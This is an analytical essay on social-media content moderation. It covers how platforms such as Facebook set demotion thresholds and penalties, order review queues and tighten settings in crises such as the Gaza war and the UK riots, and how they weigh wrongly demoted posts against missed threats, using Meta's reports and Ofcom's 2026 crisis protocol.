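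A company may also count the engagement it loses by demoting posts. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a 2020 briefing at which staff proposed to stop boosting posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares. Zuckerberg was open to a test, but according to the memo on the meeting, "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff" with the company's measure of engagement. That decision concerned reshares, but the same reasoning would raise the threshold for demoting threats. If every demotion in the example also lost the company 1 unit of engagement, whether or not the post was innocent, the threshold would rise from 0.20 to 0.40.

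Politics can also influence the penalty. A leaked Facebook memo, *Political Influences on Content Policy*, says that the communications and public policy teams often blocked changes that could harm powerful political actors, including changes to algorithms. Facebook replied that the team writing its rules also consulted staff responsible for safety, human rights and engineering, among others. This reply doesn't contradict the memo, which is about who could block a change.

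A platform can quickly change how it weighs wrongly demoting a post against missing a dangerous one. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* links that increase to Meta's cutbacks in moderation in 2025, but Meta says its own data show that the prevalence of hate speech is stable. If a company recorded how it weighs the two mistakes, it would at least be possible to tell whether a new threshold reflected a better classifier or a changed view of how bad each one is.

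### Forms of penalty

The simplest penalty is a fixed cut, such as halving the relevance score of every post above the threshold. This is easy to test but crude. With the thresholds given earlier, a post with a classifier score of 0.21 gets the same penalty as one with 0.91, while a post with 0.19 gets none.

A graded penalty grows with the classifier's score. It might rise evenly from no cut at 0.20 to a 90% cut at 0.92, so that a post at 0.56 would get a 45% cut. Meta varies its demotions with the confidence of its predictions, so it presumably uses some version of this. Grading makes sense if deeper cuts increase the harm to innocent authors faster than they increase the benefit. That seems likely, because an author may not notice losing a tenth of her readers, while losing nine tenths is close to removal. If harm and benefit both grew in proportion to the cut, every post above 0.20 should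 get the deepest cut available.

The platform can also exclude a post from recommendations. This would barely reduce the risk from the post about the brother, because the people who might go to his house are already in the group and would still see it. Facebook has said it may also stop recommending groups, Pages and people that regularly post likely violations. That would not help by tonight, though it could later keep the town's group from gaining members.

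The most drastic option short of removal is to hold the post, showing it to nobody new until a reviewer has ruled on it. While it lasts, a hold does about as much good and as much harm as removal. A ten-minute hold would do an innocent author very little harm, but a ten-hour hold could make an appeal for calm useless. The platform should also treat a released post as new, or the feed will rank it lower for the time it spent on hold.

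### How large the penalty must be

A penalty that sounds severe may change little. If a typical post has a relevance score of 1 and a provocative one has 5 because the system predicts five times as much engagement, a 50% cut leaves the provocative post at 2.5, still well above the typical one. To push it below a typical post, the platform has to cut its score by more than 80%. In general, a post with k times the typical score needs a cut of more than

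1 − 1/k

For k = 10 that is 90%, and for k = 100 it is 99%.

Bloomberg News' *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content* describes an internal Facebook report from October 2019, which warned that even a 90% demotion would have little effect on some posts because the ranking system had amplified them hundreds of times. A post amplified 300-fold and then cut by 90% is still amplified 30-fold, so it could remain among the first things a user sees.

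Provocative posts are especially likely to score this high because they start arguments. Hagey and Horwitz report that the points system Facebook adopted in 2018 to measure "meaningful social interactions" gave a like 1 point and a substantial comment 30. Ten such comments counted as much as 300 likes, before adjustments for who was interacting with whom. The system did not distinguish approval from disapproval, and Bloomberg News reports that employees worried that criticising a post in the comments would spread it further. For example, a neighbour who comments that the brother has done nothing wrong could raise the ranking of the post she is disputing.

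The platform could avoid this by capping every demoted post's relevance score at that of a typical post, however much engagement the system predicts, and then applying the percentage cut. Among harmless posts demoted by mistake, the cap would reduce the scores of popular ones the most, so it would suit only posts with classifier scores well above the lower threshold.

### Which posts reviewers see first

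Few posts reach a reviewer. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook figures for 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. They criticise the usual practice of queuing posts that score between two fixed limits, because the number of posts and the number of reviewers on duty vary. They propose queuing a post only if the expected harm of leaving the decision to the machine outweighs the delay to other posts, which they estimate from how many similar posts are already waiting.

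Platforms also have to decide the order of the queue. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, compare the methods in use and propose a new one. Suppose three posts are waiting:

| Post | Score | Views in the last hour | Expected further views |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the brother | 0.60 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Open threat with few readers | 0.95 | 20 | 50 |
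| Celebrity's dark joke | 0.10 | 2,500 | 100,000 |

The joke's 100,000 is an average. There is a 1% chance that it will get ten million more views, and otherwise it will get almost none. Each method gives the posts a different priority:

| Method | Brother | Threat | Joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone (used at LinkedIn) | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Score × recent views (used at Meta) | 180 | 19 | 250 |
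| Score × expected further views | 1,200 | 48 | 10,000 |
| Score × (recent views + capped further views) | 1,380 | 67 | 255 |

The last row shows the new method, here with a cap of 5,000 further views. The method caps each possible outcome before averaging, so the joke's expected further views fall from 100,000 to 50. The reasoning is that a reviewer can wait to see whether the joke takes off and check it if it does. The post about the brother will almost certainly keep gaining readers, so waiting only does harm.

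Gocmen and colleagues tested the method on the real viewing histories of 14,041 YouTube videos, assigning each video a random probability of breaking a rule. The method reduced views of violating videos by at least 3.6% compared with the two methods that use views, and it needed 11 to 20% fewer reviews to match either of them. The savings may be smaller for threats, because their scores are rarely random and they can matter within hours, while the test used daily viewing data.

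All the methods that use views treat them as a measure of harm. For the post about the brother, 300 views in his own town are more dangerous than a million on another continent. A queue for incitement should therefore also account for how severe the threatened violence is, how soon it might happen and how near the readers are to the target.

Multiplying the score by views also counts a review as useful only when it catches a violation. If the platform has already demoted the post, a review that finds no violation is useful too, because the platform can lift the demotion. In the example with invented units, removing a demoted post that breaks the rule raises the gain from 4 to 5, and lifting the demotion from a post that doesn't break it avoids a loss of 1. A correct review is worth 1 unit whether the score is 0.3 or 0.9, so the score should not affect the order of review.

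### Acting before the post has spread

Reviewers and ranking penalties cannot undo the views a post already has. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) studied Facebook posts from 2,551 US news publishers and influencers around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Posts received 90% of their likes, comments and shares within 30 hours. In normal times, the posts that disappeared did so after a median of 21 hours, which prevented only about 21% of the engagement they would otherwise have received. Six days after the attack, Facebook apparently began to remove older posts, and those 1,416 removals prevented less than 1% of the posts' potential engagement.

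The study could not distinguish posts deleted by Facebook from those deleted by the publisher, and its daily checks could miss posts that disappeared within a day, so it provides little evidence about the fastest removals. But its findings do put an upper limit on what late demotion can achieve, because demoting a post cannot prevent more engagement than removing it at the same moment.

The best evidence about a post often comes only once people are reading it. By the time the post about the brother has three reports and a burst of comments, much of the town may have read it. The platform can start with a mild demotion based on the first score and deepen or lift it as evidence comes in. An innocent post would then lose some readers for an hour, which is a minor harm if the platform does lift the penalty.

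### The temptation to demote on weak evidence

The strongest objection to this approach is that a wrong demotion may harm other people more than it harms the platform. Authors can't complain about demotions they don't know about, so a company that judges the harm of its mistakes by the complaints it receives will underestimate it. If it assigned a wrong demotion 0.1 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold in the example would fall from 0.20 to about 0.02, and the company could demote almost any post that mentions violence.

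Facebook gave outsiders little means of checking its demotions. When it published its demotion guidelines in 2021, it did not say how much reach a demoted post lost. Press Gazette's *Facebook shares publisher dos and don'ts to avoid content demotion* reports that Facebook's head of integrity policy said the company would keep details of how it demoted different kinds of post private "for adversarial reasons". Secrecy makes evasion harder, but it also hides mistakes. Gizmodo's list of the Haugen documents, many of which it published, includes a 2021 warning that some demotions were less accurate than they should be, and another that demotions and other restrictions were falling disproportionately on posts about Palestine. Mistakes that repeatedly affect the same people do more harm than the formula assumes. Losing half the audience for one post is a nuisance, but someone who loses it for every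 post about a war can be shut out of the debate.

Employees did not always accept weak evidence. One wrote in 2019 that the technology for detecting toxic political posts was not good enough even "for monitoring, not to mention demotion", as Gizmodo reports. But leaving a post's rank alone is not entirely neutral. Kissane quotes an internal Facebook post from March 2020 arguing that "there is no such thing as inaction on Feed", because the ranking system decides where every post goes. If it has placed the post about the brother above a cousin's holiday photo, users can't see that decision any more than they could see a demotion.

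This objection is a stronger reason to measure demotion's mistakes than to avoid demotion. Reviewers can check random samples of demoted posts instead of waiting for complaints, and telling authors that their posts have been demoted would also help. A review queue ordered by recent views also needs correcting, because demoted posts get fewer views and move towards the back. A wrongly demoted post could then stay demoted because nobody, including the reviewers, sees it. The platform can prevent this by ordering the queue by the views each post would have had without the penalty.

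## Tightening the settings in a crisis

A platform that intends to lower its thresholds or increase its penalties when violence threatens needs to plan these measures in advance, because staff who have to invent a procedure during a riot will lose hours.

### From warning signs back to normal

Meta starts by ranking countries. In *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk*, Meta directors Sissons and Isaac describe a six-monthly review of where offline violence is most likely. They write that staff use more than 60 sources, including conflict databases and the World Bank. Staff also consider events such as elections, and how central Meta's apps are to a country. Meta then prepares for the countries most at risk.

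The trigger itself is less clear. According to Meta's *How We Adapt Our Systems In Response To Heightened Risk* (2022), teams watch events offline and signals on the platform, such as the amount of violating content or a new form of abuse. When violations of a policy increase, they investigate the nature and size of the problem before choosing a measure. Meta does not specify how large the increase must be or who makes the final decision. It lists these temporary changes:

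| Setting | Change in a crisis |
|---|---|
| Likely violating content | Deeper demotion until reviewers reach it |
| Borderline content | Deeper demotion than usual |
| Accounts with recent, repeated violations | Deeper demotion of their posts |
| Widely shared posts | Demotion to slow their spread |
| Messenger | Fewer forwards of each message |
| Search | Fewer suggested searches |
| Profiles | Hidden friends lists |

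The list dates from December 2022, and the entry for borderline content may be obsolete, since Meta ended its standard demotion of that category in 2023. Hiding friends lists could help someone like the suspect's brother, whom a crowd might otherwise find through his relatives.

In December 2021, Meta explained in a note added to Sissons and Isaac's article that it may demote a post while its teams investigate, even when the predicted probability of a violation is very low. How far it demotes the post depends on that probability and on local conditions. In Meta's example, a post with a 25% chance of being hate speech may be demoted less than one with a 50% chance.

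Meta admits that stronger demotion of likely violations may also reduce the reach of posts that its systems have flagged in error. A deeper penalty makes each existing mistake more harmful, and a lower threshold adds new ones. This invented example shows the effect of lowering the threshold:

| Threshold | Posts flagged | Violations | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
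| 0.40 | 400 | 270 | 130 | 68% |
| 0.25 | 900 | 430 | 470 | 48% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.40 to 0.25 adds 160 violations and 340 wrong flags, so only about a third of the newly flagged posts break the rule. Precision across all posts above 0.25 is 48%, which may sound tolerable for a mild demotion, but that figure includes the easy cases that were already flagged at 0.40. To watch for side effects, reviewers should therefore sample the posts that the change added. Sampling everything above 0.25 would make the change look better than it was.

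Meta turns a measure off once the signals return to normal and it judges that the risk has subsided. But a measure can lower the signals by itself. If demotion halves the views of threatening posts, users will report fewer of them, even if people are writing as many as before. A platform that relies on user reports could then restore full reach too early. It would do better to loosen the settings in steps and rely on information that ranking affects less, such as police records of attacks.

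### Limits that ignore what a post says

Lowering a threshold helps only if the classifier works in the language people are using. Content-neutral limits avoid this problem. In *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked internal post, Facebook staff working on societal violence planned to test three of them:

- A *reshare speed limit* slows posts that are passing quickly from one sharer to the next.
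- *Reshare depth demotion* lowers the rank of posts at depth 2 or more. An original post has depth 0, a share of it has depth 1, and a share of that share has depth 2.
- The last limit removes from the ranking formula a prediction of the engagement a post will gain further down the chain of shares. Facebook had already removed it for posts that its classifiers labelled as civic or health content. Staff wanted to extend the change to all posts, because the civic classifier missed many in at-risk countries.

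The limits on speed and depth penalise posts that are already spreading. Removing the prediction ends the advantage that the ranking system gave to posts likely to spread.

Depth demotion matters most for posts that would otherwise keep gaining readers. Suppose 1,000 people see an original post. In the growing chain below, each group of viewers shares it with a group 1.5 times as large, while in the fading chain each new group is half as large. The demotion halves the reach of every share from depth 2 onwards.

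| Depth | Growing chain | Growing, with limit | Fading chain | Fading, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 2,250 | 1,125 | 250 | 125 |
| 3 | 3,375 | 844 | 125 | 31 |
| 4 | 5,063 | 633 | 63 | 8 |
| Total | 13,188 | 5,102 | 1,938 | 1,664 |

Under the limit, the growing chain loses 61% of its views and the fading one loses 14%. From depth 2 on, each group in the growing chain is 0.75 times the size of the one before, so the chain starts to die out. A weaker limit that kept this ratio above 1 would slow the post's growth but not stop it.

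Facebook planned to apply each limit to 1% of users for a month and compare those users with another 1%. It would do this in most of the countries it considered at highest risk, but not in the United States. Staff would track inflammatory content, misinformation, "Essential Content" and measures of the company's growth.

The staff expected the limits to work because they had found them to have the "highest recall" against potentially violent content in crises such as those in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. This is plausible, especially as Facebook's classifiers had gaps in languages such as Amharic and Oromo. However, a platform could reach 100% recall by slowing every post, including harmless ones. The staff gave no figures for recall or precision, and did not define content that could lead to violence. The document also contains no results from the experiment, which would not have measured violence.

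A colleague objected in the comments that the evidence linking reshare depth to harmful content came only from the US. The reply was that Facebook had already seen depth demotion reduce inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, and that there was some analysis for India and Indonesia. The experiment was supposed to provide firmer data.

These limits would do little against the post about the suspect's brother. Members of the town's group see the original, which has depth 0, so the post can reach everyone who might go to his house without being reshared. A politician who writes to ten million followers doesn't need reshares to reach them either. The limits are better suited to a rumour that travels from one town to the next.

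The staff considered content-neutral limits "more defensible" than classifiers because they do not require a judgement about each post. But the limits can affect some people more than others. Someone with few followers needs reshares to reach a large audience, while a newspaper or a government does not. A resident's warning about a blocked road, a family's appeal for a missing child and a doctor's list of open clinics may all spread through long chains of reshares. Corrections are especially vulnerable, since a limit imposed a day after a rumour starts slows the correction after the rumour has already spread freely. Tracking "Essential Content" might have revealed some of this damage, though the staff did not explain what the category included.

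### India, Ethiopia and the United States

Facebook used depth demotion during India's 2019 election. The Wire, which reviewed internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, reports that the company brought in emergency measures towards the end of voting, partly because user reports had risen. Before the sixth round of polling, a video of a road accident in West Bengal began to spread. Its captions called Bangladeshi and Rohingya migrants terrorists and claimed they were attacking security forces.

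Facebook demoted all civic posts in India at depth 2 or more. It also gradually lowered the thresholds of what staff called "engagement classifiers" in Hindi, English, Tamil and Bengali, so that it could watch for effects on publishers. At some point it demoted everything from 583 groups that spread civic misinformation. Staff estimated the benefit of acting on these groups at 3% of all known misinformation. That is a small gain for a penalty that also covered the groups' accurate posts, and the estimate excludes misinformation Facebook had not found. The documents, as The Wire describes them, do not show whether any of these measures reduced violence.

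Facebook changed both its ranking and its rules in Ethiopia in 2021 as armed conflict worsened, according to Ndegwa and Smith's *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia*. The company demoted posts that had passed through a chain of two or more people, posts that its systems considered likely hate speech, and posts from accounts with recent, repeated violations. It also classified the whole country as a "Temporary High Risk Location", which meant removing veiled threats, such as general demands for revenge or action, and calls to bring weapons to particular places.

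Under that classification, the post telling people to go to the brother's house would probably break the rule, so a reviewer could remove it. But a classifier trained on decisions under the ordinary rule would still give veiled threats low scores. Lowering the threshold would catch some of them, though the platform would also need reviewers who knew about the change and could read the language.

Ndegwa and Smith report that between May and October 2021 Facebook and Instagram acted on more than 92,000 pieces of content in Ethiopia for hate speech, and found about 98% of them before any user reported them. The 98% excludes hate speech that Facebook missed, so it does not measure recall. They give no figure for demotion. The best evidence that demotion worked there is the staff member's comment about inflammatory content, which included no numbers.

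The American case mainly concerns when to end emergency measures. Facebook prepared similar measures for the November 2020 election, known internally as "break the glass" measures. They included steps to slow the spread of posts declaring that Donald Trump had won. Haugen told CBS that Facebook turned the measures off once the election was over. Facebook replied that it had rolled them back only as conditions returned to normal, and had kept some in place until February 2021. On 6 January, during the attack on the Capitol, it announced further restrictions, including more demotion of content that probably broke its rules.

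Facebook may well have relaxed its measures too soon. The danger did not end on election day, because the result was still disputed and Congress had yet to certify the vote. But this does not show that keeping every measure on would have prevented the attack. Trump could reach his supporters through television and rallies, and they could organise on other networks. Late action had little effect on engagement, at least for the older posts that Goldstein and colleagues studied after the attack.

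### Lower thresholds during the war in Gaza

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and Israel's military response, Meta lowered the threshold at which its classifier for violent and graphic content removed posts automatically. The Oversight Board records that the change applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in every language. Meta wanted to miss fewer violations while it had too few reviewers, but the Board pointed out that the lower threshold would also cause more posts to be removed by mistake.

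The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that Meta normally hid Instagram comments that its system scored as at least 80% likely to be hostile. Meta had lowered this threshold to 40% for much of the Middle East, then to 25% for the Palestinian territories. The Board's account concerns a different tool, the classifier for graphic posts, and gives no percentages, so it can't confirm or contradict these figures. If the newspaper's figures are right and the scores were calibrated, up to three quarters of the comments just above the lowest threshold were not hostile.

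Meta normally adds a *strike* to an account when it removes a post, and enough strikes lead to restrictions or suspension. During the war, it tried to limit the damage from mistakes by withholding strikes when a matching bank had identified the post as a copy of a known violation. This was sensible, but as the Board describes it, the exemption did not cover posts removed by the classifier with the lowered threshold, where mistakes were probably more common.

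One of the removed posts was an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. Meta later restored it behind a warning screen but excluded it from recommendations. The Board accepted the warning screen but concluded that the exclusion was inconsistent with Meta's responsibility to respect freedom of expression.

Meta had a reasonable case for its restriction, since recommendations show posts to people who don't follow the author and many of them don't want to come across a dying child, but the warning screen already let them choose whether to look. The Board's objection is stronger for evidence of a possible war crime than for ordinary gore, because the public has an interest in seeing that evidence. The objection also applies to incitement. When a reviewer clears a post the classifier flagged, the platform should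 also lift the demotion, unless it has a separate reason to keep it.

By 11 December 2023, 65 days after the attack, Meta had not restored the original thresholds. The war was still going on, so the company may have kept the changes deliberately. However, the longer such a measure lasts, the less it resembles an emergency setting, and the more its mistakes accumulate for people who write about the war every day.

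### Ofcom's crisis protocol

The British regulator Ofcom has tried to make platforms prepare for crises. Its work followed the murders of three girls at a Taylor Swift-themed dance class in Southport, England, in July 2024. False claims about the attacker spread online, and riots broke out in several parts of the country. According to Ofcom's *Southport evaluation letter to Secretary of State and assessment records* (2026), the regulator told the government in October 2024 that it would propose a crisis protocol. It published the final version, *Crisis response protocol* (2026), on 9 June 2026.

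Unrest was under way at the time after a knife attack in Belfast, and it spread to Scotland, parts of England and other parts of Northern Ireland (Ofcom, *Crisis response protocol criteria and internal assessment methodology*, 2026). On 10 June, Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding civil unrest in Belfast* (2026) reminded platforms of their existing duties to protect people from illegal content. The new protocol was not yet in force, but DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that Ofcom was urging companies to adopt it early.

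Ofcom defines a crisis as an extraordinary situation with "a serious threat to public safety in the UK". It must also be highly likely that the threat resulted from, or will cause, a significant increase in illegal content or content harmful to children on a service. Only certain harms count, mainly terrorism, hate, harassment and threats, and foreign interference. The crisis may be local and may begin abroad. A threat to one man in a small town would probably not qualify, and even if it did, a large platform might not notice it in time.

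The protocol applies to large services with at least a medium risk of one of these harms, and to services of any size with a high risk. Ofcom included small services because illegal content often starts there before spreading to larger ones. Each company should decide in advance which indicators to watch, such as news reports, warnings from the police or a rise in complaints. It should also name a crisis team that includes senior staff, and deploy the team as soon as reasonably practicable after determining that a crisis is occurring or likely.

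Ofcom leaves the choice of tools to the companies. Its examples include assigning more moderators, updating their guidance, searching for keywords and having people check viral posts. Companies may also lower classifier thresholds or demote posts, though Ofcom's examples include neither. Ofcom acknowledges that a company may favour speed over accuracy and make more mistakes. It considers a higher risk of wrong flags likely to be proportionate because crises are rare. That trade-off is reasonable for a demotion that lasts a few hours, but less so for a removal that nobody later reviews.

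Large services should also open a dedicated channel for the police to contact them during a crisis, because the police might learn of a planned gathering before the platform does. The police cannot use this channel to bypass the legal process for obtaining users' data.

When the crisis ends, or after 90 days if that comes sooner, the company should record its key decisions and assess how well the protocol worked. It does not have to publish this review or send it to Ofcom, but Ofcom can ask for it. The 90-day limit is useful because it forces a company to decide whether a measure should continue. The tighter settings may stay in place after that, since Ofcom expects companies to handle longer emergencies through their ordinary procedures. Ofcom estimates that a large service would spend up to about £47,000 to prepare the protocol, train the team, open the police channel and review one crisis.

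The government laid the measures before Parliament on 18 June 2026. Ofcom's *Draft amendments No. 2 to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* (2026) provides for 40 days of scrutiny, and for the measures to take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them. They could have come into force by the autumn, but it is unclear whether they did. In November, Ofcom's *Statement* (2025), updated with its later decisions, described the protocol as "already accelerated" without giving a date. In *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, Murray (2026) presented a separate package to Parliament on 16 November, including a measure on illegal content in children's recommendations. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that even when the protocol is in force, companies will be able to use other methods if they can show that these meet their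 legal duties.

#### Objections to the protocol

The protocol does not seem to give Ofcom or the government emergency powers, though some members of the public feared it would. Antoniou (2026), in *Ofcom introduces crisis response measures under the Online Safety Act codes*, confirms that Ofcom cannot formally declare a crisis, and each company decides for itself whether there is one. Companies must take account of certain official notices about threats to the public, but a notice alone does not establish that there is a crisis.

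Giving companies this discretion also makes it hard to establish afterwards whether they reacted too late. Several organisations told Ofcom that the definition was vague and asked what counted as a "significant increase". Ofcom answered that no single number would suit every service, because their normal levels of illegal content differ. That is true, but Ofcom could have asked each company to write down its own number beforehand, so that reviewers could later check the company's response against it.

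The think tank Demos wanted companies to respond within eight hours, citing evidence that harmful content peaks in the first hours of a crisis. Ofcom agreed that speed mattered but declined to set a deadline. It requires companies to act as soon as reasonably practicable, but only after they have decided that there is a crisis, so a company that takes two days to decide might still comply.

Other critics questioned whether online content causes offline violence at all. Ofcom replied that its definition does not assume an automatic link, and cited evidence that offline events often lead to more hate and threats online. That evidence is a good reason to have more moderators ready in a crisis, but it provides less support for the claim that moderating this content will prevent attacks.

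The protocol's most serious gap concerns rumours. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, argued that weaknesses in the underlying law limit what the protocol can achieve. Misinformation can be lawful, and the false communications offence does not cover people who believe what they share. Ofcom replied that it could not extend the protocol to lawful misinformation, except where the content is harmful to children under the Act. The chair of a parliamentary committee raised the issue again in the House of Commons after the Belfast riots, and Westminster Brief's *Ofcom crisis response protocol* reproduces the exchange. In Southport, false claims about the attacker spread before the riots, and many of the people who shared them probably believed them. A platform that only followed the protocol could wait to act until the posts became threats, when a crowd might already be outside a mosque.

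## Limiting wrong demotions

A classifier built to detect threats will also flag posts by people who report threats, condemn them or receive them. Lowering the threshold in a crisis adds to these mistakes just when people are writing most about violence.

### Innocent posts that look like threats

After the post about the suspect's brother, members of the town's group might write any of these:

| Invented post | Why a classifier might flag it |
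|---|---|
| "Police are looking into calls to burn down a house on Mill Road" | A news report uses the same words as the threat |
| "Whoever wrote that he should hang ought to be ashamed" | The condemnation repeats the threat |
| The brother's screenshot of a message saying "you're next" | The threat is real, but he received it |
| "My mum will murder me if I miss the funeral" | Hyperbole |
| "Hang the lot of them", about the town council | A stock phrase of political anger |

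Wrongly demoting the screenshot would do the most harm, because it would hide the brother's plea from people who could help. Meta's rule lets people repeat a threat to condemn it or warn others, so a reviewer would quickly clear the first three posts. But the same words appear many times in the classifier's training data, labeled "violating".

Meta acknowledges in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* that people often express disdain by threatening violence in ways they don't mean seriously. These threats are hard to distinguish from serious ones. Christopher, in *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech*, quotes a Facebook post from around the US elections of November 2026 in which the writer asked "So are we wearing camo or what?" and apologised because this would be their first civil war. It reads like a joke. Another post showed a sniper on a roof with the caption "Vote from the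 rooftops", which Christopher explains as a euphemism for taking up arms if voting fails. A classifier trained to ignore jokes about civil war might also ignore the sniper post.

Political slogans are often violent if taken literally. Iranian protesters use a phrase that wishes death on Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader at the time, to mean "down with Khamenei". The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) lists this phrase and a post that figuratively expressed dislike of Japan's prime minister as examples of political speech that Meta should allow. Meta made the opposite mistake during the British riots of 2024, when it left up an image of a giant man chasing Muslim men, with a time and place to gather. Meta saw no target or threat in the image, but the Board wrote in its *Multiple Case Decision* that this conclusion "strains credibility".

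Dialect causes a different kind of error, because the training labels can be wrong. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers trained on popular datasets of tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. The annotators had misread the dialect, and the models learned to do the same. Annotators called fewer of these tweets offensive when they were told which dialect a tweet was probably in. The study is old and covers offensive language rather than threats, so its figures don't describe current classifiers. Its explanation still applies, because a more powerful model trained on the same labels would reproduce the annotators' mistakes more faithfully.

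Newer models can also flag rough language too readily. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) tested language models on Bluesky posts. When the human annotators all agreed on a post, the models were better at identifying rude posts than at identifying posts that weren't rude.

### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta decided it was making too many mistakes of this kind. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one to two in every ten of the millions of pieces of content it removed each day in December 2024 may have been removed by mistake. The estimate excludes actions against large spam attacks. Meta turned off automated systems that made too many errors, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. For less severe violations, it would rely more on user reports before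 acting.

In the January announcement, Meta also said that it demoted too many posts merely because its systems predicted a violation, and that it would drop most of these demotions and require greater confidence for the rest. Violence and incitement was still on the list of likely violating content in 2026, so Meta appears to have kept demoting suspected threats, presumably with a higher threshold. In the earlier example, where a correct demotion gained 4 units and a wrong one lost 1, the best threshold was 0.20. Raising it to 0.50 would imply that a wrong demotion loses 4 units instead of 1.

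Zuckerberg presented the change as a trade-off in which Meta would catch "less bad stuff" but take down fewer innocent people's posts. The digital rights group EFF (2025) was encouraged by Meta's admission that automated flagging caused mistakes, and noted reports that some of these mistakes had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content.

The rarer hateful posts are, the more innocent posts a stricter classifier wrongly flags for each extra hateful one it catches. Olivier Boutin, a doctoral student whom Christopher interviewed, compares a classifier that catches 95% of hateful speech and wrongly flags 1% of other posts with one that catches 99% and wrongly flags 5%. He says there is no right answer. If 100 posts in 100,000 are hateful, the second classifier catches four more of them and wrongly flags about 4,000 more innocent posts. That is about a thousand mistakes for each extra catch,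 which would be hard to defend even for a mild demotion.

### Meta's figures since the change

Meta has published these results:

| Period | Mistaken removals | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change in views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | US mistakes down by half | About 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
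| Q2 2025 | US mistakes down by over 75% | Higher, no figure | Work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | Under 10% on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new reviewer training, which changed the labels |
| Q4 2025 | Similar, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | About 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Most other kinds of violation stayed about as common as before. Bullying and harassment rose slightly on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and rose again in the third quarter.

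Graphic violence takes up about three times as large a share of Facebook views as it did before the policy change. Some of that increase may not be real. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes most of that quarter's rise to how retrained reviewers labelled the samples, and the company has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence. But the new policy caused some of the increase, because *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rise to the changes that reduced mistakes. The latest increase, reported in the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), came more than a year after the policy change, and wars or attacks could well explain it. These figures don't cover incitement, which is a separate category.

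Fewer removals may also explain part of the drop in mistakes. A company that removes half as many posts will make half as many mistakes even if its precision is no better. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, made this objection to Meta's first-quarter figures, and Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) likewise explains that more removals produce more mistakes even when precision is stable. Ynetnews reports that automatic removals of harmful content fell by about half, from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after. That could account for the initial halving of US mistakes. By the second quarter, though, mistakes had fallen by more than 75%, which suggests that precision improved as well.

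Many mistakes remain. Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025, or about 400,000 a day, and more than 16.2 million on Instagram, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in the following quarter.

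The overall precision of 91% is almost no guide to how precisely Facebook identifies violence and incitement. Each quarter, Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam but fewer than ten million pieces of content for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 8 million suspected threats with 60% precision, its overall precision would still be 91%, even though two in five of the suspected threats were innocent. Meta measures precision separately for each kind of harm to calculate its total number of mistakes, so it could publish the figure for threats.

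These figures also cover only removals. Meta has not reported how many innocent posts regained their reach when it dropped most demotions of predicted violations, the part of the change that matters most here. The few public figures on demotions suggest that people rarely review a post before it is demoted. INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, found in Meta's reports under EU rules that Facebook had demoted 65,115 items for hate speech. All but ten of those demotions were automatic, compared with 72% of the removals for hate speech.

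### Threats against members of Congress

The strongest criticism of the change came in *Safety Off*, a June 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The report used language models to categorize Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, 50 from each party, and compared the comments made in the six months before and after the change. Violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600 and included calls to murder, assault and rape politicians, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen*.

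The total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Dividing each count by the total gives a rather different picture:

| | Before | After | Change in number | Per 10,000 comments | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 8.2 to 13.6 | 1.7 times |
| Hateful comments | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times | 31 to 54 | 1.7 times |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | 71 to 71 | None |

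More than half of the fourfold rise in threats thus came with the increase in total comments. The growth in comments won't reassure a member of Congress who receives four times as many threats, but it matters for judging whether moderation got worse.

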